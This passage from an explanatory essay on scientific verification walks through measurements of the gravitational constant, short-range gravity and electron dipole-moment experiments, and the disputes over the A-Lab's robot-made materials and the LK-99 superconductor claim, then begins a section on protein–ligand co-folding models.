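Cavendish measured the gravity between lead balls in 1798. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, he hung a wooden beam by its middle from a thin wire, with a lead ball at each end, and placed two much heavier balls nearby. The balls attracted each other, so the beam turned until the twist in the wire balanced the attraction. He timed the beam as it swung freely to find out how stiff the wire was.

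Newton's law says that two masses attract each other with a force G m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. Let the beam have length L, each heavy ball have mass M, and the centres of neighbouring balls be a distance r apart. If the beam turns by an angle θ and takes a time τ for a full free swing, then, neglecting the beam's own mass and the pull of each heavy ball on the far light one,

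G = 2π²L r²θ / (M τ²).

The mass of the light balls cancels out, and people can measure the other quantities with a ruler, a scale, a clock and some way to read a small angle. Anyone can see the beam move when the heavy balls move, but calculating G from the angle also requires Newton's law, the theory of twisted wires, and confidence that nothing else is pushing the beam. Cavendish reported his result as the density of the Earth, about 5.45 times that of water, which corresponds to a value of G about 1% above the modern one.

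Physicists have improved the balance greatly since then, but their results still disagree. CODATA's recommended value for the gravitational constant is 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with an uncertainty of 22 parts per million (ppm). It combines sixteen measurements that are inconsistent with one another, so the committee multiplied all their stated errors by 3.9 before averaging. This was an improvement on *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), where the factor was 14 for the eleven values then available. In *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, Kumar (2026) reanalysed the sixteen measurements. If the stated errors were right, a standard measure of the measurements' total disagreement should be about 15, but it is 196. Kumar estimates that the true errors are about three times as large as the stated ones.

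The largest outlier came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. According to *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, BIPM physicists measured G in two ways in 2001, once by letting the balance turn and once by using a voltage to hold it still, and the two results agreed. They then built a second balance, and its result, published in 2013, agreed with the first. This gave them good reason to trust their result, yet all of these values were well above those from other laboratories. Similar agreement persuaded people in Perrin's case, but the BIPM's methods had far more in common with each other than did measurements based on the blue of the sky and on a cloud of resin.

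In 2016 the second balance went to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger's team spent years repeating the measurement. Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French one, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to alter the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret amount and seal the number in an envelope. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024.

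NIST's value for G was lower than the French one. NIST's press release of April 2026 gives 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹, a difference of 0.0235%. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) in NIST's database gives (6.67366 ± 0.00020) × 10⁻¹¹, a difference of 0.0281%. With either figure, the two results from the same balance differ by six or seven times their combined stated error.

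The NIST team also made the large masses out of two materials and used both of the French methods. Kumar lists the four results (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with their stated errors):

| Material | Balance free to turn | Balance held still by a voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.674021 (30 ppm) | 6.673642 (23 ppm) |
| Sapphire | 6.673636 (94 ppm) | 6.672637 (38 ppm) |

In the right-hand column, the results for copper and sapphire differ by about 150 ppm, several times the stated errors. The press release calls the results virtually identical, which is fair by everyday standards.

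An AI system looking for new physics might propose a force that attracts copper slightly more than sapphire, and these figures would seem to support it. Kumar's analysis suggests that a fixed measurement error could explain part of the pattern. In all four setups that can be compared, the twisting force came out about 1.9 × 10⁻¹² newton-metres larger with the balance free than with it held still. A fixed error of that size matters more for sapphire, which is less dense and so pulls less strongly. If the whole error lay in the voltage method, correcting it would remove about half of the 150 ppm. Nobody knows what causes the error, but Kumar proposes repeating the experiment with the masses at different distances to learn more. When gravity's pull gets stronger, a fixed error should shrink as a fraction of the signal, while a calibration error should not.

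The physicist Michael Ross told Science News, in *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, that it would completely break physics if the disagreements between measurements of G were real. An overlooked error is much more likely. Either way, the measurements clearly rule out a theory that predicts G = 6.70, but they can't yet rule out one that changes the strength of gravity by a hundredth of a per cent.

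Satellite orbits let us measure the product of G and the Earth's mass far more precisely than tabletop experiments measure G, but they can't give us either value separately. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) notes that two recent values of this product differ by only 1.6 parts in 100 million. A theory could raise G by 0.02%, lower the Earth's mass to match, and still predict every satellite's path. A model can even predict orbits well without containing any correct forces. Separating G from the Earth's mass requires an experiment with masses that people can weigh.

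### Gravity below a tenth of a millimetre

Physicists have also used torsion balances to ask whether gravity follows Newton's law at very short distances. Some theories with extra dimensions of space, or with new light particles, imply that it doesn't. Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, explain the usual way of describing a departure, which is to write the gravitational energy of two masses as

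V(r) = −(G m₁m₂ / r) [1 + α exp(−r/λ)].

Here α is the strength of the extra force compared with gravity, and λ is roughly the distance over which it acts. Experimenters measure the attraction at several distances and check whether it changes as Newton's law predicts. This does not require an accurate value of G, so it avoids most of the trouble described above.

It is difficult to bring two objects very close together without letting any other force swamp their gravity. Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020), in *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, hung a thin platinum disc from a fibre above a second disc that slowly rotated. Both discs had patterns of holes that repeated 18 and 120 times around the circle. As the lower disc turned, its gravity twisted the upper one back and forth 18 and 120 times per turn, so the physicists looked for twisting at those rates, which most disturbances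 would not share. They placed a gold-coated metal foil, 10 µm thick, between the discs to block electric forces, and took measurements with the discs between 52 µm and 3 mm apart.

The experimenters used gravity to calibrate the balance. Three spheres of about 1.1 kg circled the apparatus and pulled on three tiny spheres attached to the upper disc. The spheres were centimetres apart, a range at which other experiments had confirmed Newton's law to one part in a thousand. The readings came out 1.2% too high, so the experimenters corrected the scale. The calibration assumed Newton's law only at distances where nobody disputes it, so using it in a test of that law was not circular.

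The foil does not block magnetic fields, and the Earth's field slightly magnetises platinum. The team applied magnetic fields to measure this effect, found that it contributed about 1% of one of the signals, and subtracted it. An earlier version of the experiment had detected gravity between two objects of only 200 milligrams, but the team did not publish that result because there were hints of an error they couldn't identify.

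Newton's law fitted all the data very well. Lee and colleagues concluded, with 95% confidence, that any extra force as strong as gravity must have a range under 38.6 µm, and that the largest extra dimension must have a radius under 30 µm. Manley (2024) notes in *Microscale torsion resonators for short-range gravity experiments* that only torsion balances a few centimetres across have detected forces as weak as gravity at separations below 100 µm.

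The limit weakens quickly at shorter ranges because of the exponential in the formula. At a separation of 52 µm, a force with a range of 38.6 µm keeps about a quarter of its strength relative to gravity. With a range of 10 µm it keeps 1 part in 180, and with a range of 5 µm, 1 part in 33,000. An AI-made theory could therefore include a force a thousand times stronger than gravity, with a range of 5 µm, and pass this test. Other kinds of experiments search at those distances, where the forces between atoms are more of a problem.

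Lee and colleagues, like Cavendish, measured the angle of a hanging object. They then compared their measurements with theoretical predictions that depended on seventeen measured properties of the apparatus, including the density of the glue in the holes. None of this is exotic physics, and a patient outsider could check most of it, but doing so would take much longer than counting grains.

### The electron's electric dipole moment

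As far as anyone can tell, an electron's negative charge is perfectly centred. If it were slightly displaced along the axis of the electron's spin, the electron would have an electric dipole moment, which physicists express in e·cm, the electron's charge multiplied by a distance in centimetres. A dipole moment would mean that the laws of physics distinguish between forwards and backwards in time. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, allows for this only to a minute degree. It predicts a dipole moment of about 10⁻³⁵ e·cm, according to the collaboration's summary of *ACME III*, the next large experiment. Many proposed theories with new particles predict a much larger one, so a dipole moment large enough to detect today would be a clear sign of new physics.

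An electron with an electric dipole moment would have slightly different energies when its spin points along an electric field and when it points against it, and the difference would grow with the strength of the field. Experimenters use electrons inside molecules because some molecules contain fields around 100,000 times stronger than any laboratory can apply. Roussy, Caldwell and colleagues (2022) reported one such experiment in *A new bound on the electron's electric dipole moment*. Working at JILA, a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado, they trapped about 20,000 charged molecules of hafnium fluoride at a time. They put the electrons in a mixture of the two spin directions, waited up to three seconds, and counted how many molecules ended up in each state. They worked out the energy difference, expressed as a frequency, from how the counts changed with the waiting time.

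They did this for about 620 hours and detected some 100 million ions. Like Schlamminger, they hid the answer from themselves, in their case by adding an unknown number to the frequency until they had finished the analysis. The final value was −14.6 µHz (millionths of a cycle per second), with a statistical error of 22.8 and an estimated systematic error of 6.9. To convert this into a dipole moment, they divided by a factor of 1.11 × 10³¹ µHz per e·cm:

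−14.6 / (1.11 × 10³¹) ≈ −1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ e·cm.

This differs from zero by much less than its error, so the dipole moment is smaller than 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ e·cm, with 90% confidence. If an atom were enlarged to the size of the Earth's orbit, a displacement of 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ cm would grow to about the width of an ordinary atom. A University of Chicago thesis, *Toward a Next-Generation Measurement of the Electron Electric Dipole Moment* (2026), still gives this as the best limit. The ACME III experiment, now in its final stages, aims for a sensitivity of about 10⁻³¹ e·cm.

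The conversion factor depends on the electric field acting on the electron inside the molecule, about 23 billion volts per centimetre, which nobody can measure directly. *Electric Dipole Moments as Precision Probes of CP-Violating Top-Quark Interactions in SMEFT* (2026) explains that factors of this kind come from calculations of atomic and molecular structure. This dependence matters little as long as the result is zero. If the true field were 10% weaker than calculated, the limit would rise from 4.1 to about 4.6 × 10⁻³⁰, which would hardly change what it excludes. The calculation would matter more if an experiment found a dipole moment, because the value would then be only as accurate as the calculated field.

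A second assumption, that no unknown interaction between the electron and the atomic nucleus contributes to the frequency shift, makes a much bigger difference. Such an interaction could produce the same shift as a dipole moment, and one frequency cannot determine two unknown quantities. By Roussy and colleagues' figures, a dipole moment of 10⁻²⁹ e·cm, more than twice the headline limit, would produce no shift if there were also a nuclear interaction of about one part in a billion (in the usual units) with the right sign. They therefore combined their result with one from the earlier ACME experiment, which used thorium monoxide, a molecule in which the two effects mix in a different proportion. With both effects allowed, the limit on the dipole moment is 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ e·cm, about five times weaker than the headline limit.

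The experiment still excludes a great deal for something that fits in one laboratory. In many theories, the dipole moment is proportional to

g² sin φ / M²,

where M is the mass of the new particles, g is how strongly they interact with electrons, and φ is an angle that describes how far they violate the symmetry. If sin φ is close to 1, as Roussy and colleagues expect in theories that explain why the universe contains more matter than antimatter, the result rules out broad classes of new particles up to energies of about 10¹³ electronvolts. That is roughly ten times what the Large Hadron Collider can reach directly. ACME's earlier and weaker limit had already cast doubt on a theory called split supersymmetry, according to Physics World's *Smaller limit on electron's electric dipole moment puts supersymmetry in doubt*.

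The formula also shows that a theory with lighter particles can still fit the limit if φ is smaller. With sin φ = 0.01, the excluded mass falls by a factor of ten. An AI system that adjusted its theories to fit existing limits would find this quickly, and the experiment could not show that the adjusted theory was wrong. A theory can also avoid the limit if its new particles affect only the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *An improved direct limit on the muon electric dipole moment*, looked for the effect in muons circulating in a ring at Fermilab. Their limit, which Techno-Science's *An elusive electrical property of the muon* gives as 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ e·cm, is about 27 billion times weaker than the electron's.

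### Small, simple and precise

It is tempting to think that a small experiment must be easy to interpret, or that a precise one must be trustworthy. These experiments all fit in a room, but they have little else in common:

| Experiment | Precision | Theory needed to get from the reading to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Perrin's grains | N within about 18% | A suspension behaves like a gas |
| The gravitational constant | 22 ppm, after enlarging the errors | Newton's law, and a model of every other force on the balance |
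| Gravity at 52 µm | About 1% | Newton's law at larger distances, and a detailed model of the discs |
| The electron's dipole moment | About 23 µHz in a frequency of around 100 Hz | The structure of a molecule, and which new effects are possible |

A simple experiment can also be large. In 1851, Foucault hung a pendulum on a 67-metre wire in the Panthéon in Paris, and visitors could watch the direction of its swing slowly turn over the day.

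High precision tends to require more theory, because it means accounting for small effects that a rough measurement can ignore. Schlamminger, for example, had to consider air pressure, which Perrin could ignore. Every correction adds an assumption that, as Duhem argued, could be at fault if the result is surprising. So there is a good case for using a rough measurement when it is enough to test the claim, such as a value of N that is wrong by a factor of two. Most false theories of new forces need a more precise test, because an effect as large as 18% would probably have been noticed long ago.

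Some theories could pass all of these tests. An AI system might, for example, propose a new particle with a mass of 0.02 electronvolts that produces an attraction exactly as strong as gravity and treats the two directions of time alike. The force would have a range of about 10 µm. It would not noticeably change the weight of Perrin's grains, which comes from the whole Earth, and it would vanish over the centimetres between the masses in a measurement of G. It would give the electron no dipole moment, so even a more sensitive search for one would not reveal the particle. The short-range balance comes closest to detecting the force, which would still be too weak at 52 µm. Vibrations prevented Lee and colleagues from bringing their discs any closer, and they have been building a system to reduce the vibrations. Manley proposes using much smaller balances, made from ribbons of silicon nitride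 with weights attached, which could work at separations that ordinary torsion balances cannot reach.

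## New materials made by a robot laboratory and a superconductor claim that failed

People can check a claim that a new material can exist by trying to make it. They then have to identify what they have made, which is often harder. Two disputes from 2023 were about that second step. In July, a start-up in Seoul announced a room-temperature superconductor, and within about a month other laboratories had shown that it was not one. In November, researchers at a robot laboratory in California reported 41 new compounds. They and their critics disagreed for more than two years about what the robots had made, and parts of the dispute are still open.

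### The A-Lab's 17 days

The robot laboratory, the A-Lab, belongs to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described its first long run in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. In the original version, they reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of continuous work.

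The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated and known crystal structures. The team picked compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of measured structures. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each compound. Robots weighed and mixed the starting powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. Software then estimated what the powder contained. If the target made up more than half of it, the A-Lab stopped; otherwise it tried another recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, so the headline result depended on how accurately the software analysed several hundred X-ray patterns.

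### Reading a powder pattern

A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so for any spacing between layers of atoms, some crystals lie at the angle Bragg's law requires to reflect X-rays from those layers. A graph of X-ray intensity against angle therefore shows a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, the smallest box of atoms that repeats through the crystal. Their heights depend on which atoms are where in the cell, because X-rays scatter from electrons and different elements have different numbers of them.

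Working back from the pattern to a structure is hard, because the pattern squashes a three-dimensional arrangement into one line, and different arrangements can give the same line. Chemists therefore usually start from proposed structures and use Rietveld refinement, a method that Hugo Rietveld published in 1969. The analyst lists the phases (distinct crystalline substances) that might be in the powder and supplies a structure for each. A program then adjusts the amounts of the phases, the sizes of their unit cells and the widths of the peaks to bring the calculated pattern as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

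R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ],

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more influence to the more precise points. A perfect fit scores zero.

Rietveld refinement can only test structures that somebody has supplied, and a wrong structure can fit the data well. A mixture of two known compounds may produce a diffraction pattern like that of one new compound. Two elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin with 50 and antimony with 51, can swap places in a structure and hardly change the pattern.

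Disorder causes the most trouble. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium share the same set of positions at random, in any proportion. Chemists call this a solid solution, and many oxides and phosphates form them too. But the Materials Project's calculations, which use an approximation called density functional theory, need a definite element at every position. The database therefore lists an ordered arrangement even when the real compound is disordered. The two versions can have nearly identical X-ray patterns, so a known disordered compound can easily be mistaken for a new ordered one.

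The A-Lab used machine learning to interpret its diffraction patterns. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the phases that might appear, including the target's structure as calculated by the Materials Project. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, such calculations overestimate a crystal's volume by 4.3% on average, so the team first used machine learning to shrink the structures. A second AI system, rewarded for lowering R_wp, then carried out Rietveld refinement. Its training data were eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The team tested it on three mixtures of two other substances, and it recovered their proportions reasonably well. This was a narrow range of substances for a system that would have to analyse compounds drawn from 33 elements.

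### The case against the new compounds

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media that the X-ray analysis had serious problems. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined him in a fuller study, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined 43 compounds, which were the original 41 and two that the A-Lab's staff had made by reheating failed samples. In 36 of the 43, the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder. They sorted the problems with those 36 into four kinds, and many compounds had more than one:

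| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is so poor, often missing strong peaks, that it proves nothing | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| A disordered version was already known, and nothing shows that this sample is ordered | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The 24 cases in the third row are two-thirds of the successes, and Leeman and colleagues think most of them are the known disordered compounds. Five of the 43 are relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment. Variants of it date back to ancient Egypt, and people have lost and rediscovered them several times since.

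Only one of the 36, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of the four errors, and it wasn't new either. Mineralogists described it in 2023 as the mineral crocobelonite. Leeman and colleagues agreed that the A-Lab had made this compound and probably two others as predicted, which is 3 out of 58, or 5%. All three were in the literature before the A-Lab's paper appeared, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

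Leeman and colleagues' own fits were rough. They did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published graphs, and they said that others could improve on the results. But their main argument doesn't need a perfect fit, because a pattern that known substances explain about as well as a new one is not evidence for the new one. This doesn't show that the new compound is absent, and they noted that other recipes might yet produce the predicted structures.

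### One compound worked through

Magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, is one of the two compounds that needed human help. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, with a cubic unit cell about 4.2 Å across (1 Å, or ångström, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Each cube holds four metal atoms and four oxygen atoms. The Materials Project predicted that in Mg₃NiO₄ the nickel atoms would sit at the corners of the cubes and the magnesium atoms at the centres of the faces. The metal atoms would then form flat layers half a cube apart, with every second layer half nickel and the layers in between all magnesium.

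This arrangement repeats only after a full cube, so the X-ray pattern should have several peaks that a random mixture of the metals would not produce. The first of them is for d = 4.203 Å. With the usual copper X-ray source, whose wavelength is 1.541 Å, Bragg's law gives

sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so 2θ ≈ 21.1°.

If the metals are mixed at random, every layer is on average a quarter nickel. At 21.1° the waves from neighbouring layers are then equally strong and exactly out of step, so they cancel, and the first peak appears at about 37°.

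The A-Lab's pattern has no peak at 21.1°. The A-Lab team also published a structure file for this compound with the metals mixed at random, although their paper claimed the ordered version.

The cube's size shows what the sample probably was. In a solid solution, the edge of the cube changes almost in proportion to the composition, a rule called Vegard's law. Leeman and colleagues give 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide, 4.1718 Å for nickel oxide and 4.20311 Å for the A-Lab's sample. The fraction of the metal atoms that are nickel is therefore about

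(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26,

very close to the 0.25 in the formula Mg₃NiO₄. So the powder had the right composition, but it was a member of a familiar series of solid solutions. The A-Lab's own supplement now cites a 1992 paper whose authors made most of that series, from 6% to 86% nickel.

### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had no doubt that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

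In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published a correction in Nature. They had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. They judged the other four inconclusive from X-rays alone, because known phases could produce similar patterns. They dropped the forty-first compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis. Leeman and colleagues' 36 compounds are a different set, which includes the two made with human help.

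The authors also wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the reported success rate has fallen from 71% to 63%. A table in the corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for all but four of the 42 compounds that the authors confirmed, judged inconclusive or made with human help.

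The critics were largely right about novelty. The two sides' published positions still conflict over whether a disordered product counts as a success. Szymanski and colleagues say it does if it keeps the target's overall composition and crystal structure, because calculations of this kind cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues call it untenable to treat the ordered and disordered versions as the same material, because disorder can change how an oxide conducts electricity or responds to a magnet. The critics have the better argument if the purpose is to check the prediction. The Materials Project calculated the energy of an ordered crystal, and making a disordered one does not show that the calculation was right.

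They also disagree about what the patterns prove. Szymanski and colleagues say that in all 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues say that in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data are also consistent with the A-Lab not having made the target. Much of this disagreement follows from the argument about disorder, because one side counts a disordered phase as the target and the other counts it as a different, known phase. Some of it has another source, as with K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃. Leeman and colleagues fitted that pattern with a known phosphate that contains titanium but no chromium, together with ordinary chromium oxide, which accounted for peaks that the original fit had missed. If their fit is right, the target is absent under either definition.

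The amount of target in the powder also matters. In the sample meant to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues found a disordered version of the target, but it made up only 21% of the sample by weight, alongside another known compound and leftover ingredients. The A-Lab was supposed to keep trying until the target made up more than 50%. The corrected paper says many samples contain prominent by-products, so a confirmed success means only that the target is present, possibly with impurities.

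### What simpler tests could have settled

Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the composition of any new material as well as its structure, and several chemical societies require their authors to do this. A composition test needs less theory than a refinement, but it would not have helped with Mg₃NiO₄ because the ordered crystal, the disordered crystal and an unreacted mixture of the two oxides all contain three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. Weighing the powder before and after heating would not have helped either, since the reaction gives off no gas.

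Density sounds more promising. In the A-Lab's product, four metal atoms and four oxygen atoms take up 4.20311³ ≈ 74.25 Å³. In a mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide that had not reacted at all, the same atoms would take up

3 × (4.214³ / 4) + 4.1718³ / 4 ≈ 74.27 Å³.

Both have a calculated density of about 4.37 g/cm³, and the 0.03% difference would be very hard to measure in a powder. The ordered version should have almost the same density. Its melting point would probably be no more useful than its density, because heat tends to scramble an ordered arrangement well before the crystal melts.

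The disputed phosphate CaNi(PO₃)₄ should have almost the same X-ray pattern as a known compound that contains nickel but no calcium. An electron microscope can identify the elements in a single grain from the X-rays they give off, so it could show whether calcium and nickel occur in the same grains. The same test could show whether the chromium in the sample of K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, another disputed phosphate, is in the phosphate or in separate grains of oxide. Analysing the whole powder at once would give only its average composition, which would be the same either way.

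The A-Lab's team did run such a test on CaCr₂P₂O₉, a target they had failed to make. They found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, when the ingredients had contained about 0.66. Some of the phosphorus had evidently escaped during heating, so one can conclude with very little theory that the powder could not have consisted entirely of the target.

The ordered and disordered versions of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differ mainly by a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°, so a slightly wider scan would have been enough to tell them apart. In other compounds the order may be too subtle for X-rays, and chemists would need neutrons, which scatter from nuclei and can often distinguish elements that scatter X-rays similarly. Neutron diffraction needs a reactor or an accelerator, and chemists still have to run a refinement on the results.

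An independent group can also make the compound again and study it more thoroughly. Leeman and colleagues mention one such study, in which Yamamoto and colleagues found that the layers of the tantalum compound Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇ stack in a different order from the one predicted.

Chemists who use robot laboratories now tend to leave the final check of the results to people. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset from the A-Lab, contains 1,950 refinements that software proposed and researchers then confirmed or rejected, though neither could resolve a small fraction of the possible phases. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which covers 240 syntheses, a diffraction specialist compared every automated result with alternative fits. This caution seems justified, because when *MatDiffract* (2026) tested a standard program on 875 measured single-phase patterns, the program's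 first choice was right only 68.7% of the time. But specialists don't read patterns much faster than they used to, while the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

### LK-99

The Seoul start-up's material, LK-99, is a lead phosphate in which copper replaces about one lead atom in ten. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. Every superconductor known in 2023 needed extreme cold or enormous pressure, so one that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure would have been very valuable.

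No AI system was involved in the claim, but computer simulations made it look more plausible. Several groups quickly calculated how electrons would behave in LK-99, and some early results suggested that it might superconduct. *The crystal structure of Pb10(PO4)6O revisited* (2023) points out that these groups had to build their models from older data on related compounds without copper. The results also depended on which of two kinds of lead position the copper took. In *Symmetry breaking induced insulating electronic state in Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023), the simulated material tended to be an insulator when copper took one of them. Someone relying on simulations alone could therefore have concluded either that LK-99 might superconduct or that it was an insulator.

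The recipe was public and needed only a furnace and fairly ordinary chemicals. Timokhin, Chen and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed it and found no sign of superconductivity (*Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, 2023). An Indian group reported the same in *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023). By 23 August, less than a month after most people first heard of LK-99, dozens of laboratories had tried to reproduce the result, according to the University of Illinois Department of Chemistry (2023).

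Failed attempts to reproduce a result like this don't refute the claim on their own, for the reason Duhem gave. The fault may lie with the sample instead of the theory. Some samples did turn out to be wrong. *On the synthesis methodologies to prepare Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023) reports little or no copper in the products tested, so a defender of LK-99 could fairly have said that those products were not LK-99.

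A better refutation had to explain what the Korean team had seen. Their best evidence was a tenfold drop in resistivity, from about 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres, as the sample cooled through 104.8 °C. Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn’t a superconductor* (2023) recounts that the chemist Prashant Jain recognised that temperature. Copper sulphide, Cu₂S, changes its crystal structure at that point, and its resistance falls. The recipe uses ingredients that contain sulphur and leaves 17 parts of copper for every part of LK-99, so copper sulphide was a likely by-product. The Korean team had reported finding it in their powder.

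Several laboratories then tested copper sulphide and LK-99 separately. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) found that the resistivity of pure copper sulphide fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 near 400 K (127 °C). The drop came 13 degrees lower on cooling than on warming, which is typical of a change in crystal structure. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reported that washing the copper sulphide out of a sample removed the jump in resistivity. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) found that samples made by the published recipe behaved much as the Korean team had described, but a sample free of copper sulphide did not. The resistivity of that sample was above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, at least 50 trillion times the lower Korean value.

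Puphal, Akbar and colleagues at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart avoided the by-product by growing single crystals from ingredients without sulphur (*Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, 2023). The crystals were purple-brown and transparent, whereas good conductors are normally opaque. Physicists have reported a few transparent superconductors, however, so the group also tried to measure the resistance, which was more than several million ohms. The crystals contained copper throughout, though unevenly, and the average amount was in the range that the Korean team had specified.

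The magnetic test was just as clear. A material's susceptibility, χ, measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field, and a perfect superconductor has a χ of −1. Puphal and colleagues gave a value of about −0.000145 for their crystal. They appear to have made a slip in converting units, because the figures they report (a magnetic moment m of −1.04 × 10⁻⁷ A·m² in a field B of 1 tesla, for a crystal with a volume V of 9 mm³) imply

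χ = μ₀m / (BV) = −(4π × 10⁻⁷ × 1.04 × 10⁻⁷) / (1 × 9 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ −0.0000145,

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. The slip doesn't matter to the argument. Even the larger value is nearly 7,000 times too weak for a superconductor.

None of these groups tested the original Korean samples, so they could not rule out a trace of an unidentified superconductor in those samples. But copper sulphide accounts for the drop in resistivity, which leaves little reason to suspect one.

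### Why one dispute ended so much sooner

Like Priestley with his water levels, both teams had sound readings but misidentified what they had measured, which in their case was a powder. The resistance of the Korean sample did fall tenfold, and the A-Lab's X-ray peaks were where the machine recorded them.

The LK-99 dispute was easier to settle than the A-Lab dispute because the claim concerned a bulk property of the material. A superconductor has vastly less resistance than an insulator, and people can measure the difference with a current, a voltmeter and Ohm's law. The ordered and disordered versions of Mg₃NiO₄ differ by a few X-ray peaks, such as the one at 21.1°, and understanding why those peaks matter requires some crystallography. Many laboratories also made their own LK-99, whereas most of the argument about the A-Lab was between two groups interpreting the same X-ray patterns.

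The LK-99 tests needed some crystallography. Puphal and colleagues used X-ray diffraction and Rietveld refinement to show that their crystals were LK-99. Nobody disputed that step, so for this purpose resistance still counts as a measurement that needs little theory.

Somebody checking an AI system's proposed materials could therefore ask the system to predict a numerical value for a bulk property of each one before anyone makes it. Measuring that property afterwards would show whether the material does what the system said it would, which is often what the user cares about. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence that the material has the predicted structure. For example, many of the A-Lab's targets were oxides or phosphates that one would expect to conduct electricity poorly, and a prediction of high resistance would probably have come true even if the powders in the furnace had never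 reacted.

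## Predicted protein and drug complexes against binding tests

Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Drug designers want to know how the atoms of the two fit together and how strongly they bind. The fit is a question about structure, like the one that divided the A-Lab's team and its critics. Binding strength is easier to measure, as LK-99's resistance was. AI systems called co-folding models predict the structure, and some also predict the binding strength.

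### What a co-folding model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many proteins have a pocket that a small molecule, called a ligand, can fit into. A co-folding model predicts the positions of the atoms in both the protein and the ligand from the order of the amino acids and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds. Widely used examples are AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Boltz-2 from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Chai-1 from Chai Discovery.

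The models start with the atoms in random positions. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) describes the procedure for Boltz-2. At each step, the program adds a little random noise to the positions, a neural network estimates where the atoms belong, and the program moves them part of the way there. The noise shrinks with each step until the atoms settle. Different random numbers can lead to different structures, so users often run a model several times and keep the structure with the highest confidence score. The networks learned where atoms belong from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that about 100,000 structures of proteins with ligands are available for training.

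To score a prediction, researchers lay the predicted protein over the measured one and calculate the root-mean-square deviation of the ligand,

RMSD = √[ (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n ],

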